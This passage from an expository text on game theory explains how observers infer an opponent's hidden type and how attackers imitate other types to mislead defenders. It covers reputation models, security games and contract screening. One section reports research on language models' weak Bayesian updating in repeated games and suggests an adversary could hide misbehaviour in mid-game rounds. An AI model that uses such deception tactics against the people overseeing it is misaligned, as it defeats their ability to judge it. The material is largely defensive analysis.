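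Imitation can also remain worthwhile when customers have independent evidence about the firm's type. Suppose they see the firm's effort and, after each round, a report on its type that is wrong 40% of the time. The reports would eventually reveal the type. But in a model that Mailath and Samuelson take from Thomas Wiseman and Ju Hu, a very patient ordinary firm can still count on an average payoff of about 1.77. The reports never make customers completely certain, so unexpected high effort can still sharply raise their belief that the firm is the commitment type. This guarantee disappears if the reports are wrong less than about 22% of the time.

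### When imitation can last

Cripps and colleagues' proof relies on the imitator being repeatedly tempted to deviate. If the imitator would choose the imitated behaviour anyway, the record contains no lapses. For example, a dishonest bank clerk who would steal only from an unguarded vault behaves honestly whenever the vault is guarded. A record of those days, however long, does not distinguish this clerk from an honest one.

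Cripps and colleagues give a less obvious exception, in which a commitment type exerts high effort exactly half the time. Customers are then indifferent between the two products, so they can buy the customised one somewhat more often after a good result. If this difference in buying is the right size, an ordinary firm is also indifferent between high and low effort and can imitate the commitment type for ever.

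Imitation can also last if the player's type changes. Mailath and Samuelson adapt a model by Christopher Phelan in which customers see the firm's effort, but a new owner may take over without their knowing. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover after each round, half of new owners are committed to high effort, and payoffs in each round count 1% less than those in the round before. In the equilibrium they construct, play depends on how likely customers currently think it is that the owner is committed.

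| Belief that the owner is committed | Customers buy customised | Ordinary owner makes high effort | Belief after high effort | Belief after low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% of the time | 47% of the time | 14% | 5% |
| 14% | always | 42% of the time | 30% | 5% |
| 30% | always | 28% of the time | 59% | 5% |
| 59% or more | always | never | 95% | 5% |

Low effort proves that the current owner is ordinary, but by the next round there is a 5% chance that a committed owner has taken over. An ordinary owner can therefore keep destroying and rebuilding its reputation indefinitely.

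Even very rare changes of owner can sustain a reputation. In *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) derive a lower limit on an ordinary player's expected payoff after any history, however bad. Suppose owners change once in 10,000 rounds on average, 1% of new owners are committed, and each round counts 0.1% less than the last. If customers see effort, an ordinary owner's average payoff is at least 1.96. Because there is always a small chance that the owner is new, customers' belief that the owner is committed never falls too low for a patient owner to rebuild it.

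Limited memory can have a similar effect. In a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, customers see only the firm's last *K* choices. In equilibrium, an ordinary firm provides good quality for *K* rounds, until its visible record is spotless, and then cheats the next customer. Customers understand this but still trust a spotless record, because the firm may be a commitment type.

Short records can also hurt the informed player. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2022) studies a seller whose consumers see its last few actions and at least the previous consumer's choice. If commitment types are rare enough, there are equilibria in which even a patient seller earns no more than if consumers never trusted it. The first consumer does not trust the seller, and later ones nearly always copy the consumer before them. Strategic sellers exert high effort often enough that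 a few good actions are weak evidence that a seller is a commitment type. A seller can eventually win trust by always exerting high effort, but in the equilibrium Pei constructs, this takes longer the more patient the seller is. If consumers saw the full record, a patient seller would get at least its Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium.

### Learning without a list of types

In most of these models, the observer knows how each type plays. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, ask how much players can learn without that knowledge. Their players start with their own beliefs about each other's strategies, choose best replies to those beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule.

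Kalai and Lehrer require only that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that the player gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using. In an infinitely repeated game, the players then eventually predict each other's play accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Gossner shows briefly why the predictions become accurate, by putting a limit on a player's total expected error. Even if the player gives the true strategy a prior of only one in a billion, the expected errors add up to at most 20.7 over the whole game. These predictions cover what will happen, but not what the other player would have done after a different move, as with the tit-for-tat partner.

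The equilibrium result depends on the game never ending. Sandroni and Werlang's *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* shows that the same condition does not ensure even approximate Nash play in long but finite games.

A grain of truth is also hard to guarantee, because an infinitely repeated game has too many strategies for any prior to give each one a positive probability. In the late 1990s, John Nachbar argued that a broad prior does not solve the problem, because a player's best reply to it may be a strategy that the opponent's prior leaves out.

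In a coin-matching game, one player wins if the two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other follows some repeating pattern and gives every such pattern a positive probability. If both did follow repeating patterns, each would eventually learn the other's pattern and win every round, but only one player can win each round. At least one player must therefore be doing something that the other has ruled out.

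*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a stronger conclusion. It shows that in some games where players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a forecast, the opponent can see the move and may change its own next move in response, which makes the forecast wrong. In these games, the forecast probability of some move is far from the true probability in a positive fraction of rounds.

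This does not contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because their condition fails in such games. The condition always holds in an equilibrium with a finite list of types, because the observer knows each type's strategy and gives each type a positive prior. It may not hold for a defender who has drawn up its own list of possible adversaries.

The example with the telltale event shows what can happen when the list is wrong. Suppose the defender still thinks hostile players have a rate of 10%, but they have cut it to 6%. The defender continues to treat each event as doubling the odds of hostility, so an average round changes the log odds by

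0.06 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) + 0.94 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) = −0.0092.

The hostile player, whose true rate is 6%, looks more benign as the record grows. Starting from even odds, the defender is 99% sure that the player is benign after about 500 rounds. In the long run, any true rate below about 7.2% leads the defender to this conclusion. The defender's forecast for the next round is close to 5%, so it predicts the player's behaviour well despite misidentifying the player.

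An informed player can also exploit such a mistake for ever. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Philippe Jehiel and Samuelson in which customers, like the observers in Ettinger and Jehiel's work, know only how ordinary firms behave on average. A patient firm varies its effort to keep customers just willing to buy the customised product, and they never work out its type. In the two-product game, its average payoff approaches 2.5, more than it would get by always making high effort.

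### Language models that infer an opponent's type

An observer may also have a good estimate of its opponent but fail to act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three language models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In the simplest games, a model repeatedly chose between A and B against an opponent that used fixed probabilities regardless of the model's moves.

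Sobotka and colleagues asked the model for its estimate of the opponent. They also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to read the estimate from the model's internal activity just before the model chose a move. The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than the model's stated ones.

In some games, the prompt described two possible types of opponent. In one game, the first type played A 28% of the time and the second played it 63% of the time. If the opponent is the first type, the relative entropy is about 0.25 per round, so 15 rounds would take a Bayesian observer from even odds to about 44 to 1 on average. Across games of this kind, the larger models' estimates identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had separate probabilities for two kinds of round.

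Sobotka and colleagues also compared each change in the estimated log odds with the change Bayes' rule requires. In Llama's internal estimates, early changes were about the right size, but later ones were too small. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes in the models' internal estimates had fallen to less than half its initial value.

The models used their estimates poorly. When the opponent had a fixed but unstated strategy, a best reply to the model's own internal estimate would have earned more than its actual play about 95% of the time. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Part of the problem was a strong preference for the action labelled A, which remained when the researchers reordered the actions.

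Good play did not always require identifying the type. The probe was least accurate at reading the type from Llama's internal activity when the prompt described the types only by their payoffs. Yet Llama chose the best reply to the true type in 94% of these games. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs without working out the type.

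The more capable models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, estimated the opponent more accurately, and their updating deteriorated more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without such reasoning, mostly acted on its own stated estimate when it had two actions available. A best reply to that estimate would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of those games, compared with 28.1% of games with three actions. Newer models have since replaced all three.

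The opponents in the two-action games did not try to mislead the models, so those results concern inference, not resistance to deception. Sobotka and colleagues found that the opponent's moves from the middle of the game were harder to recover from Llama's internal activity than the first and latest moves. An adversary might therefore behave well at the beginning and end and misbehave in between, though they did not test this tactic.

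## Defenders who learn from an adversary's attacks

A defender's only evidence about an adversary is often the attacks it has already suffered, which the adversary chose knowing that the defender would study them. Lapan and Sandler (1993), in *Terrorism and signalling*, modelled a government that doesn't know how strong a militant group is. The group attacks to force a concession. The government sees the size of the first attack, then either concedes or holds out and faces further attacks from the group's remaining resources.

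Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain that if everyone knew a terrorist group's resources, a government bound to give in eventually would do so at the start, and a group too weak to win would either give up or use all its resources at once. When only the group knows what it has, a large first attack may convince the government that the group is strong, but leaves the group with less for later if the government holds out.

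The model has a partial pooling equilibrium in which the government gives in to any group whose first attack reaches a threshold. For example, suppose a group's resources are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, and the government loses 1 for each unit spent on attacks and 3 if it gives in. Groups want the concession more than anything further attacks could achieve. If the government gives in after a first attack of 5 or more, every group with at least 5 spends exactly 5. Groups with less can't win the concession, so they may as well save everything for the second period.

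| Group's resources | First attack | Government's reply | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | Holds out | Correct |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | Holds out | Giving in would have been cheaper |
| 5 to 8 | 5 | Gives in | Holding out would have been cheaper |
| 8 to 12 | 5 | Gives in | Correct |

After an attack of 5, the group has 3.5 units left on average, so the government does better to give in and lose 3. After a quiet first period, the group has 2.5 left on average, so the government does better to hold out. These replies are the best the government can make, but it regrets them in five cases out of twelve. In three of those it gives up 3 to avoid attacks that would have done less damage, and in the other two it suffers attacks that do more than 3 in damage. Its average loss is 5.7, compared with 6 if it never gave in. Sandler and Arce report that the government also prefers partial pooling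 to never surrendering in the full model, and that intelligence is valuable because it reduces this regret. In the example, a government that knew the group's resources from the start would lose 2.6 on average.

Groups in this model want to look strong. Overgaard (1994), in *The Scale of Terrorist Attacks as a Signal of Resources*, found the same incentive when looking strong makes the government retaliate less harshly. In that case, well-resourced groups attack more than they otherwise would, so that their attacks reveal their resources.

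But some groups would rather look weak. *Look like the innocent flower, but be the serpent under't* (Hendel, 2012) models a group that attacks to attract recruits and a government that sets its security spending according to how large it thinks the group is. A large group may then imitate a small one to avoid a crackdown. The government may even do best to spend more after a quiet period than after a small attack, because a small attack suggests that the group can't mount a big one. Hendel says the model fits the behaviour of German right-wing terrorists who killed foreign shop owners without publicly claiming responsibility. A defender therefore has to know what an attacker wants before it can tell whether an attack exaggerates the attacker's strength or hides it.

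### Security games

Computer scientists study a more detailed version of the defender's problem, called a security game. The defender has fewer guards than targets, and the attacker chooses one target to attack. If that target has a guard, the attacker receives a penalty and the defender a reward; otherwise, the attacker receives a reward and the defender a penalty. An attacker's type consists of its reward and penalty for each target.

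The defender usually moves its guards around at random, so what matters is each target's coverage, the probability that it has a guard:

attacker's expected payoff = (1 − coverage) × reward + coverage × penalty.

In the standard version, the defender first commits to a level of coverage for each target (a Stackelberg commitment), and the attacker observes the patrols before choosing a target. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) notes that Los Angeles Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use scheduling systems based on such models.

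The best coverage depends on the attacker's type, which the defender rarely knows. Researchers have designed algorithms that try different coverages and record which target the attacker picks under each. If an attacker attacks a heavily guarded target when a lightly guarded one is available, it must value the first target highly. Each attack rules out some possible payoffs, until the defender knows enough to calculate its best coverage.

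A defender can learn an attacker's payoffs from its attacks if the attacker is myopic, because each attack then reflects its true payoffs. Most research on learning in security games made that assumption. An attacker who cares about later rounds can choose attacks that mislead the defender, much as the player in Ahmadi and colleagues' games exploits a learner that only counts past moves.

### Misleading attacks in short games

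*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who looks ahead. In their main model, the two sides move at the same time in each round and see all past moves. After each attack, the defender updates its belief about the attacker's type by Bayes' rule. Nguyen and colleagues prove that there is always an equilibrium in which both sides respond only to the record of attacks and ignore where the guards have been. This makes the game much easier to solve.

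They then solved games with randomly generated payoffs and measured how often an attacker lied, meaning it attacked a target that was not its best choice for that round. Each result is an average over 220 games.

In games with two types, two rounds and between 4 and 12 targets, attackers lied most when the defender started out unsure of their type, because a defender who is nearly certain is hard to mislead. Attackers also lied more when there were more targets, since they had more ways to mislead the defender and more to gain by it.

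Adding a third round made attackers somewhat more likely to lie in the first, because they would have longer to benefit from the lie. Lying also peaked at a higher prior on the attacker's true type. If the defender already suspects the attacker's true type, the attacker needs more than one false move to change the defender's mind, and three rounds give it time to repeat the lie. Attackers that had been honest in the first round sometimes began lying in the second if the prior on their true type was low, but hardly ever if it was high.

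With three types and eight targets, the prior on the attacker's own type again mattered most, and the split of the remaining probability between the other two types mattered less. Extra guards discouraged lying. A lie is meant to draw guards away from the target the attacker wants, so it achieves little when the defender can cover nearly every target.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared a naive defender, who assumed that every attack was myopic, with one who expected deception, in games with three rounds, two types and five targets. Against the naive defender, a deceptive attacker gained much more than a myopic one, and the defender lost much more. Both effects were much smaller when the defender expected deception. All the defenders used Bayes' rule, so the naive defender's error was in the likelihoods it used.

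The forewarned defender knew every type's payoffs and could calculate the equilibrium, but this is slow and took more than 24 minutes for a game with three rounds and five targets. The results show what an attacker could gain by lying, but not how often real attackers lie, because the payoffs were random numbers and the attackers were perfectly rational.

An attacker who cares about the future can still play honestly in one special case. Suppose there are two targets, two attacker types and one guard, and the defender announces its coverage before each attack, without randomising over what to announce. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if all rewards are positive and all penalties negative, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always makes the myopic choice. They see this as some justification for the older assumption. But the result applies to a defender who plays the equilibrium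 strategy, whereas the learning algorithms described above follow a fixed procedure.

### Two kinds of poacher

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows how honesty can fail against a fixed procedure. Its example also has two targets, two types and one guard. A ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B because black-market prices vary over the year.

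| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger gets | Type A gets | Type B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known type A poacher, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then earns 0 on average from attacking either area. The standard assumption is that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers, because the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer that option with a tiny change in coverage. The poacher therefore attacks area 1, and the ranger gets 1/2. Against a known type B poacher, the ranger should patrol each area half the time, and gets 0. If poachers were honest, the ranger would average 1/4.

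To find out which type of poacher it faces, the ranger could patrol area 1 three fifths of the time and see which area the poacher attacks. An honest type A poacher would attack area 1, for an average payoff of 0.6, and an honest type B poacher would attack area 2.

Type A has good reason to lie. If it attacks area 2 during this trial, it gets −0.2 instead of 0.6, but the ranger then takes it for type B and patrols each area half the time. The poacher can attack area 1, as type B might, and get

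1/2 × (−1) + 1/2 × 3 = 1

on every later visit, instead of 0. The lie costs 0.8 and pays for itself on the next visit. Type B has nothing to gain by imitating type A, so both types behave like type B. The ranger can't tell them apart, and its average falls from 1/4 to 0.

Gan, Xu and colleagues propose that the ranger commit in advance to a policy that specifies how it will patrol against each type of poacher it thinks it has identified. In this example, the best policy treats apparent type A poachers as before. For apparent type B poachers, it raises the patrol of area 1 to just above one half, so that a real type B poacher prefers area 2.

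| Poacher behaves like | Patrol of area 1 | Area attacked | Ranger gets | Type A gets | Type B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 3/4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Type B | Just over 1/2 | 2 | −0.005 | −1/3 | 0 |

A type A poacher must now also attack area 2 to pass for type B, but it values area 2 too little for this to be worthwhile. Each type does best by being honest. The ranger averages 0.2475, almost as much as if lying were impossible. If the ranger used the best single patrol against everyone, it would get 0.

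Imitation can do far more damage than this. Gan, Xu and colleagues give another game in which a good policy earns the defender 0.5, while a defender who ignores deception can get arbitrarily close to zero. Imitation can also be harmless or even helpful. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player commits first, the second player can pretend to prefer mutual cooperation. The first player then commits to cooperating, and both do better than if the second player had been honest.

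### The lie that makes learning worthless

Type A gains so much by imitating type B because type B's payoffs are almost exactly the opposite of the ranger's. When an attacker's payoffs are exactly opposed to the defender's, the defender does best to commit to its maximin strategy, the coverage that gives it the highest payoff at whichever target is worst for it. Gan, Guo and colleagues proved that if an attacker can imitate any type, one of its best lies always leads the defender to this strategy.

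Their example has two targets and one guard. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gets 3 for a success at target 1, 1 for a success at target 2, and 0 for a failure. Against an honest attacker, the defender covers target 1 three quarters of the time and target 2 one quarter. The attacker attacks target 1 and gets 3/4 on average, while the defender loses 1/4. If the attacker instead behaves as though both targets were worth 1, the defender covers them equally. The attacker still attacks target 1 but now gets 3/2 on average, and the defender loses 1/2.

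The proof can be put in four steps:

1. By playing its maximin strategy, the defender can guarantee itself some payoff *v* against any attacker. Whatever type it thinks it has found, it will therefore choose a coverage that it expects to earn at least *v*.
2. The defender's payoff from an attack rises with the coverage of the target. The target that the attacker hits must have at least enough coverage to give the defender *v*.
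3. The attacker's payoff falls as coverage rises. No lie can earn it more than an attack on its favourite target when every target has only this minimum coverage.
4. There is a maximin strategy that gives every target exactly this minimum, so an attacker who induces it gets the most that any lie could achieve.

In the example, *v* is −1/2 and the minimum coverage is 1/2 at each target. The attacker does best by attacking target 1, where it gets 3 × 1/2 = 3/2. When the maximin strategy leaves every target partly covered, all the attacker's best lies lead the defender to play that strategy. One such lie is to claim payoffs exactly opposed to the defender's.

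A defender can calculate its maximin strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so after all its observations it ends up with a strategy it could have used from the start. The attacker has taken away the benefit of learning, but the defender is no worse off than if it had used that strategy all along, since it is still guaranteed *v*.

### Finding a policy that expects imitation

The defender can defeat this lie with a small change in coverage. When the attacker seems to value both targets equally, the defender can cover target 1 half the time and target 2 only 49% of the time. An attacker that really had those payoffs would hit target 2, so an imitator must do the same. The imitator then gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

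However, if the defender also took one percentage point of coverage from target 2 when the attacker was honest, the attacker would switch to target 2, which would have a guard only 24% of the time. The defender's average loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.76. A good policy also has to deal with all the available disguises together, because an attacker can switch to another disguise if the defender changes its response to only one. For example, an attacker could behave as though target 1 were worth 1.01 instead of 1, receive almost equal coverage, and get about 1.49 by attacking target 1.

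Gan, Guo and colleagues compare the defender's payoff against each type with what the defender would have got if that type had been honest. They look for the policy that maximises the lowest ratio of the first to the second. Maximising the defender's lowest payoff would not help to choose between policies, because no policy earns more than *v* against an attacker whose payoffs really are opposed to the defender's. For a security game with a finite list of types, they give an efficient algorithm that finds the best policy. That policy also makes honesty the best choice for every type.

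The calculation is much harder in general Stackelberg games. Gan, Xu and colleagues maximise the defender's average payoff and prove that finding even a roughly optimal policy is NP-hard. One efficient method guarantees the best possible payoff divided by the number of types, and unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee much more in every game. If attackers were honest, the defender could solve the game for each type separately, so the difficulty comes entirely from deception. It is manageable when there are only a few types, and it disappears if the defender requires honesty to be best for every type and can choose at random among several planned responses to the same type.

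Whether such a policy is worth calculating depends on which types are possible. In simulations with 100 randomly generated types, Gan, Guo and colleagues found that defenders who ignored manipulation lost very little. When they added the type whose payoffs are exactly opposed to the defender's, other types imitated it, and defenders who ignored manipulation lost much more. With the best policy, defenders then sometimes did nearly as well as they would have against honest attackers.

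Another proposed rule is for defenders who can't list the possible types. The defender calculates its usual coverage for the type it thinks it faces, then randomly picks one of the targets that this type would find equally good, favouring those that suit the defender, and steers the attacker towards it. An honest attacker has no preference among these targets, but an imitator may have a strong one. In the simulations with the added type, this rule usually did better than ignoring manipulation but not as well as the best policy.

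### Pretending to be careless

An attacker can also misrepresent how well it makes decisions. Many models of human attackers use quantal response, in which people tend to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes:

probability of attacking target *i* = e^(λ × payoff at *i*) ÷ the sum of e^(λ × payoff) over all targets.

When λ is 0, the attacker picks targets at random. As λ grows, the attacker becomes more likely to pick the best target. The defender estimates λ from past attacks and chooses the coverage that works best against an attacker with that λ.

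*Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) shows how an attacker can exploit a defender who learns from its attacks. In the paper's example, the defender can guard one of two targets.

| Guarded target | Attacked target | Defender gets | Attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −20 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

A rational attacker attacks target 1 even when it is guarded, so the defender always guards it and gets 10, while the attacker gets 1. If the attacker picks targets at random, the defender guards target 2 because leaving it open is too risky. The defender's average then falls to −9.5 and the attacker's rises to 4.5, although half of the attacks hit a guarded target.

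This deception doesn't work in zero-sum games. Whatever behaviour the attacker imitates, the defender responds with the coverage that hurts the attacker most, so the attacker only hurts itself by choosing bad targets. In simulations with 20 to 100 targets, attackers gained less from deception as the game came closer to zero-sum. A policy that divides the range of λ into intervals and fixes one coverage for each recovered much of the defender's loss in the simulations. Attackers responded to it by imitating almost the most rational behaviour allowed. Computing the policy took about 25 minutes for 100 targets.

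Real defenders estimate λ from incomplete data; rangers, for example, don't find every snare. *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response* (Nguyen and Yadav, 2022) therefore lets the defender's estimate differ from the value the attacker imitates by up to a fixed margin. It also limits how rational the attacker can appear. Attackers still gained substantially from deceiving an unsuspecting defender.

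The best response turns out to be simple. The defender never needs more than two coverages, however many estimates are possible. In an example with three targets, one guard, values of λ up to 3 and a margin of 0.25, the policy is:

- If the estimate is 0.25 or less, always guard target 2.
- If it is higher, guard the three targets 34%, 20% and 46% of the time, which is the coverage that most restricts a highly rational attacker.

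The attacker does best by attacking at random. The defender in effect agrees to leave two targets open if the attacker chooses where to attack without regard to which ones are open. The defender sets the cut-off for harsher treatment at the margin of error, so an attacker that does choose at random never receives that treatment by mistake.

Nguyen and Yadav assume that the attacker judges each disguise by the worst estimate it could produce. An attacker willing to gamble might imitate a λ of 0.1. The defender's estimate would then fall between 0 and 0.35, and if it were 0.25 or less, the attacker would get the lenient coverage while choosing its targets slightly better.

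### Hiding what the attacker can see

*Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) models an attacker whose type is its mental map. The attacker has to cross a grid to reach a goal, but it sees some regions only coarsely and must use the same rule for moving everywhere within such a region. Type 1's map is detailed near the start and coarse near the goal, and type 2's is the reverse. The defender watches the first six steps and then puts up one of two barriers near the goal. Barrier 1 works better against type 1, and barrier 2 against type 2.

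The types are equally likely. Type 2 always takes a path that suits its coarse map of the starting area. Type 1 could take another path through the obstacles, but it imitates type 2 with probability 0.358. By Bayes' rule, a defender who sees the shared path puts the probability of type 1 at

0.358 ÷ (0.358 + 1) = 0.264.

| Path | True type | Attacker gets with barrier 1 | Attacker gets with barrier 2 |
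|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Type 1 | −0.800 | 0.093 |
| Shared | Type 2 | 0.095 | −0.225 |
| Type 1's own | Type 1 | −0.670 | 0.321 |

When the defender believes the attacker is type 1 with probability 0.264, both barriers give the attacker the same average payoff of −0.141, so the defender has no reason to prefer either. This matches the visitor example, with 0.264 in place of 1/4. If 80% of attackers are type 1, they imitate only 9% of the time, and the defender's belief after seeing the shared path is again about 0.26. If only 20% are type 1, all of them take the shared path, and the defender chooses barrier 2.

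Concealment raises the attacker's average payoff by 14%, from −0.978 to −0.841, when the payoffs from the first six steps are included. Guan and colleagues let the attacker commit to its plan in advance and have the defender choose each barrier half the time. Without that commitment, type 1 would want to take the shared path every time, because it would average −0.35 there and only −0.67 on its own path. The defender could remove this incentive by choosing barrier 1 about 85% of the time. The average payoff over both types would stay the same, but all the benefit of concealment would go to type 2, which does nothing to conceal itself.

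In this game, type 1 can imitate type 2 by ignoring its detailed map. Type 2 would find it harder to imitate type 1, because its map is coarse and it might get stuck among the obstacles if it strayed from its usual path. Gan, Guo and colleagues' theorem assumes that any attacker can imitate any other, so it may overstate what an attacker with limited abilities could achieve.

### Wrong priors, missing types and broken disguises

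These models usually assume that the defender has a correct prior, but the defender may not need one to choose a good policy. In the poacher example, whether a poacher prefers to be honest depends on its own payoffs, not on how common its type is. The ranger's policy earns 0.5 against type A and loses 0.005 against type B. Ignoring deception earns the ranger 0, so the policy is better whenever more than about 1% of poachers are type A.

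The list of types matters much more, because a policy built on an incomplete list can do much worse than not trying to learn. Suppose the ranger overlooks a third type of poacher, which values a successful attack at 3 in area 1 and 1 in area 2. During the trial, this poacher attacks area 1, just as type A does, and the ranger responds by patrolling area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then attacks area 2, and the ranger loses about 0.5 per visit. The ranger's maximin strategy, which requires no learning, would have limited the loss to 0.0025.

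Small errors in the payoffs can have the same effect, because the best coverage leaves the attacker almost indifferent. If type A valued a success in area 1 at 2.9 instead of 3, it too would switch to area 2. The ranger can protect itself against this error by patrolling area 1 slightly less. If it patrols area 1 74% of the time instead of 75%, type A attacks there whether it values a success at 3 or 2.9, and the ranger's payoff falls only from 0.50 to 0.48.

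Finally, Gan and co-authors assume in both papers that an imitator never drops its disguise. A type A poacher might pretend to be type B during the trial and then attack area 1 once, when the ranger expects an attack on area 2. It would get −0.2 and then 1, a total of 0.8, while an honest type A poacher would get 0.6 and then 0. The liar would be better off even if the ranger treated it as type A from then on. Running the trial twice would prevent this, because the liar would then get a total of 0.6 and the honest poacher 1.2.

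## How a defender can make types act differently, or manage without knowing them

The ranger's best policy works because it changes what a poacher gains by lying. A defender may also be able to make an opponent give up more to lie, collect evidence the opponent does not control, or find a response that is good enough against every type.

### Raising the cost of imitation

In the visitor example with a prior of 1/2, a third of hostile visitors make ordinary requests, and the defender trusts an ordinary request with probability 2/5. Suppose the defender starts asking for documents that benign visitors already have and hostile ones must forge at a cost of *c*. A hostile visitor now gets 5*t* − *c* from an ordinary request, where *t* is the probability of trust, and still gets 2 from a large one. The two are equal when

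*t* = (2 + *c*) ÷ 5.

| Cost of forging | Hostile visitors who imitate | Ordinary requests trusted | Hostile visitor gets | Benign visitor gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 40% | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 60% | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| More than 3 | none | 100% | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

If the cost is below 3, the defender's own payoffs still determine the rate of imitation, so the cost only makes the defender more trusting, and benign visitors get all the benefit. At 3, imitation stops being profitable even against a defender who trusts everyone, and the types can separate. A defender who tried a cost of 1, then 2, and counted impostors each time would see no fall in imitation and wrongly conclude that the documents were useless.

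With a prior of 1/5, the defender already trusts everyone, so a cost below 3 changes nobody's behaviour. A cost above 3 raises the defender's average payoff from 0.2 to 0.8.

The cost also has to fall mainly on hostile visitors. If every ordinary request carried a fee of 3, the types could still separate at a prior of 1/2, but benign visitors would get 0 instead of 1.2.

### Offering a menu

In screening, the observer moves first and offers a menu from which different types will choose different items, whereas in Spence's job market workers first choose a signal and employers then respond. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz gave the standard example in 1976. An insurer that cannot tell careful customers from reckless ones can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. Reckless customers expect to claim often, so they pay for full cover, while careful ones accept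 the risk of partial cover.

The defender in the visitor example can do something similar if it can grant part of a request. Suppose everyone's payoffs from trust are proportional to the access granted. Full access is worth 5 to a hostile visitor, so slightly less than two fifths of it is worth slightly less than 2. If the defender grants only this much access for every ordinary request, hostile visitors prefer to make large requests. At a prior of 1/2, the defender averages almost 0.2 per visit instead of 0, and benign visitors get almost 1.2, as before.

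However, the menu works only if the defender can commit to it. Once only benign visitors make ordinary requests, the defender will want to give those visitors full access, and if hostile visitors expect this, they will start imitating them again.

A menu usually also has to leave some types with a profit. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, study a central planner who pays a firm without knowing its productivity. The logic is easier to see with a buyer who cares only about its own profit. Suppose each unit is worth 12 to the buyer. Producing *y* units costs a low-productivity firm *y*² and a high-productivity firm *y*²/2, and the two types are equally likely. The buyer's best menu has two contracts:

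| Contract | Payment | Low-productivity firm's profit | High-productivity firm's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 16 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 12 units | 80 | −64 | 8 | 64 |

A low-productivity firm takes the small contract. A high-productivity firm earns the same from either contract, so a tiny addition to the large contract's payment makes it take that one. The buyer averages 48.

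If the buyer knew each firm's type, it would order 6 units for 36 from a low-productivity firm and 12 units for 72 from a high-productivity one, and earn 54 on average. It can't let firms choose between those two contracts, because a high-productivity firm would earn 18 by taking the small one. The buyer therefore shrinks the small contract to make imitation less attractive, and pays the high-productivity firm 8 more than its costs.

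### The ratchet effect

Now suppose the buyer and the firm deal with each other for two years. A firm that takes the large contract in the first year reveals that its productivity is high, so in the second year the buyer offers it 72 for 12 units and leaves it no profit. A high-productivity firm that takes the small contract looks like a low-productivity one. It earns 8 in the first year and 18 in the second, when the buyer orders 6 units for 36. Revealing its type would earn it only 8 in total, so it imitates the low-productivity firm.

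Economists call this the ratchet effect because a good result now brings a harder target later. Freixas and colleagues note that managers in centrally planned economies had long known that firms underproduced for this reason.

The buyer can still get the firm to reveal its type by compensating it for the profit it will lose. In this example, the first-year payment for the large contract has to rise from 80 to 98. Alternatively, the buyer can promise to offer the original menu in both years, whatever it learns.

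| Buyer's approach | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise the same menu for both years | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| Make no promise and pay for revelation | 39 | 54 | 93 |
| Make no promise and give both types one contract in year 1 | 36 | 48 | 84 |

The promise is the best of the three, although it requires the buyer to ignore something it knows. In the second year, the buyer pays 80 to a firm that would accept 72, and orders 4 units from a firm when 6 would be more profitable. It still gains overall because a firm will reveal its type for less money when it doesn't fear the consequences.

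Freixas and colleagues study a planner who cannot make such a promise, which they consider more realistic. They find that the firm may either hide or reveal its productivity under the optimal scheme. To get the firm to reveal it, the planner may set a higher price for extra output than would be best in a single period. The payment of 98 in the example serves the same purpose.

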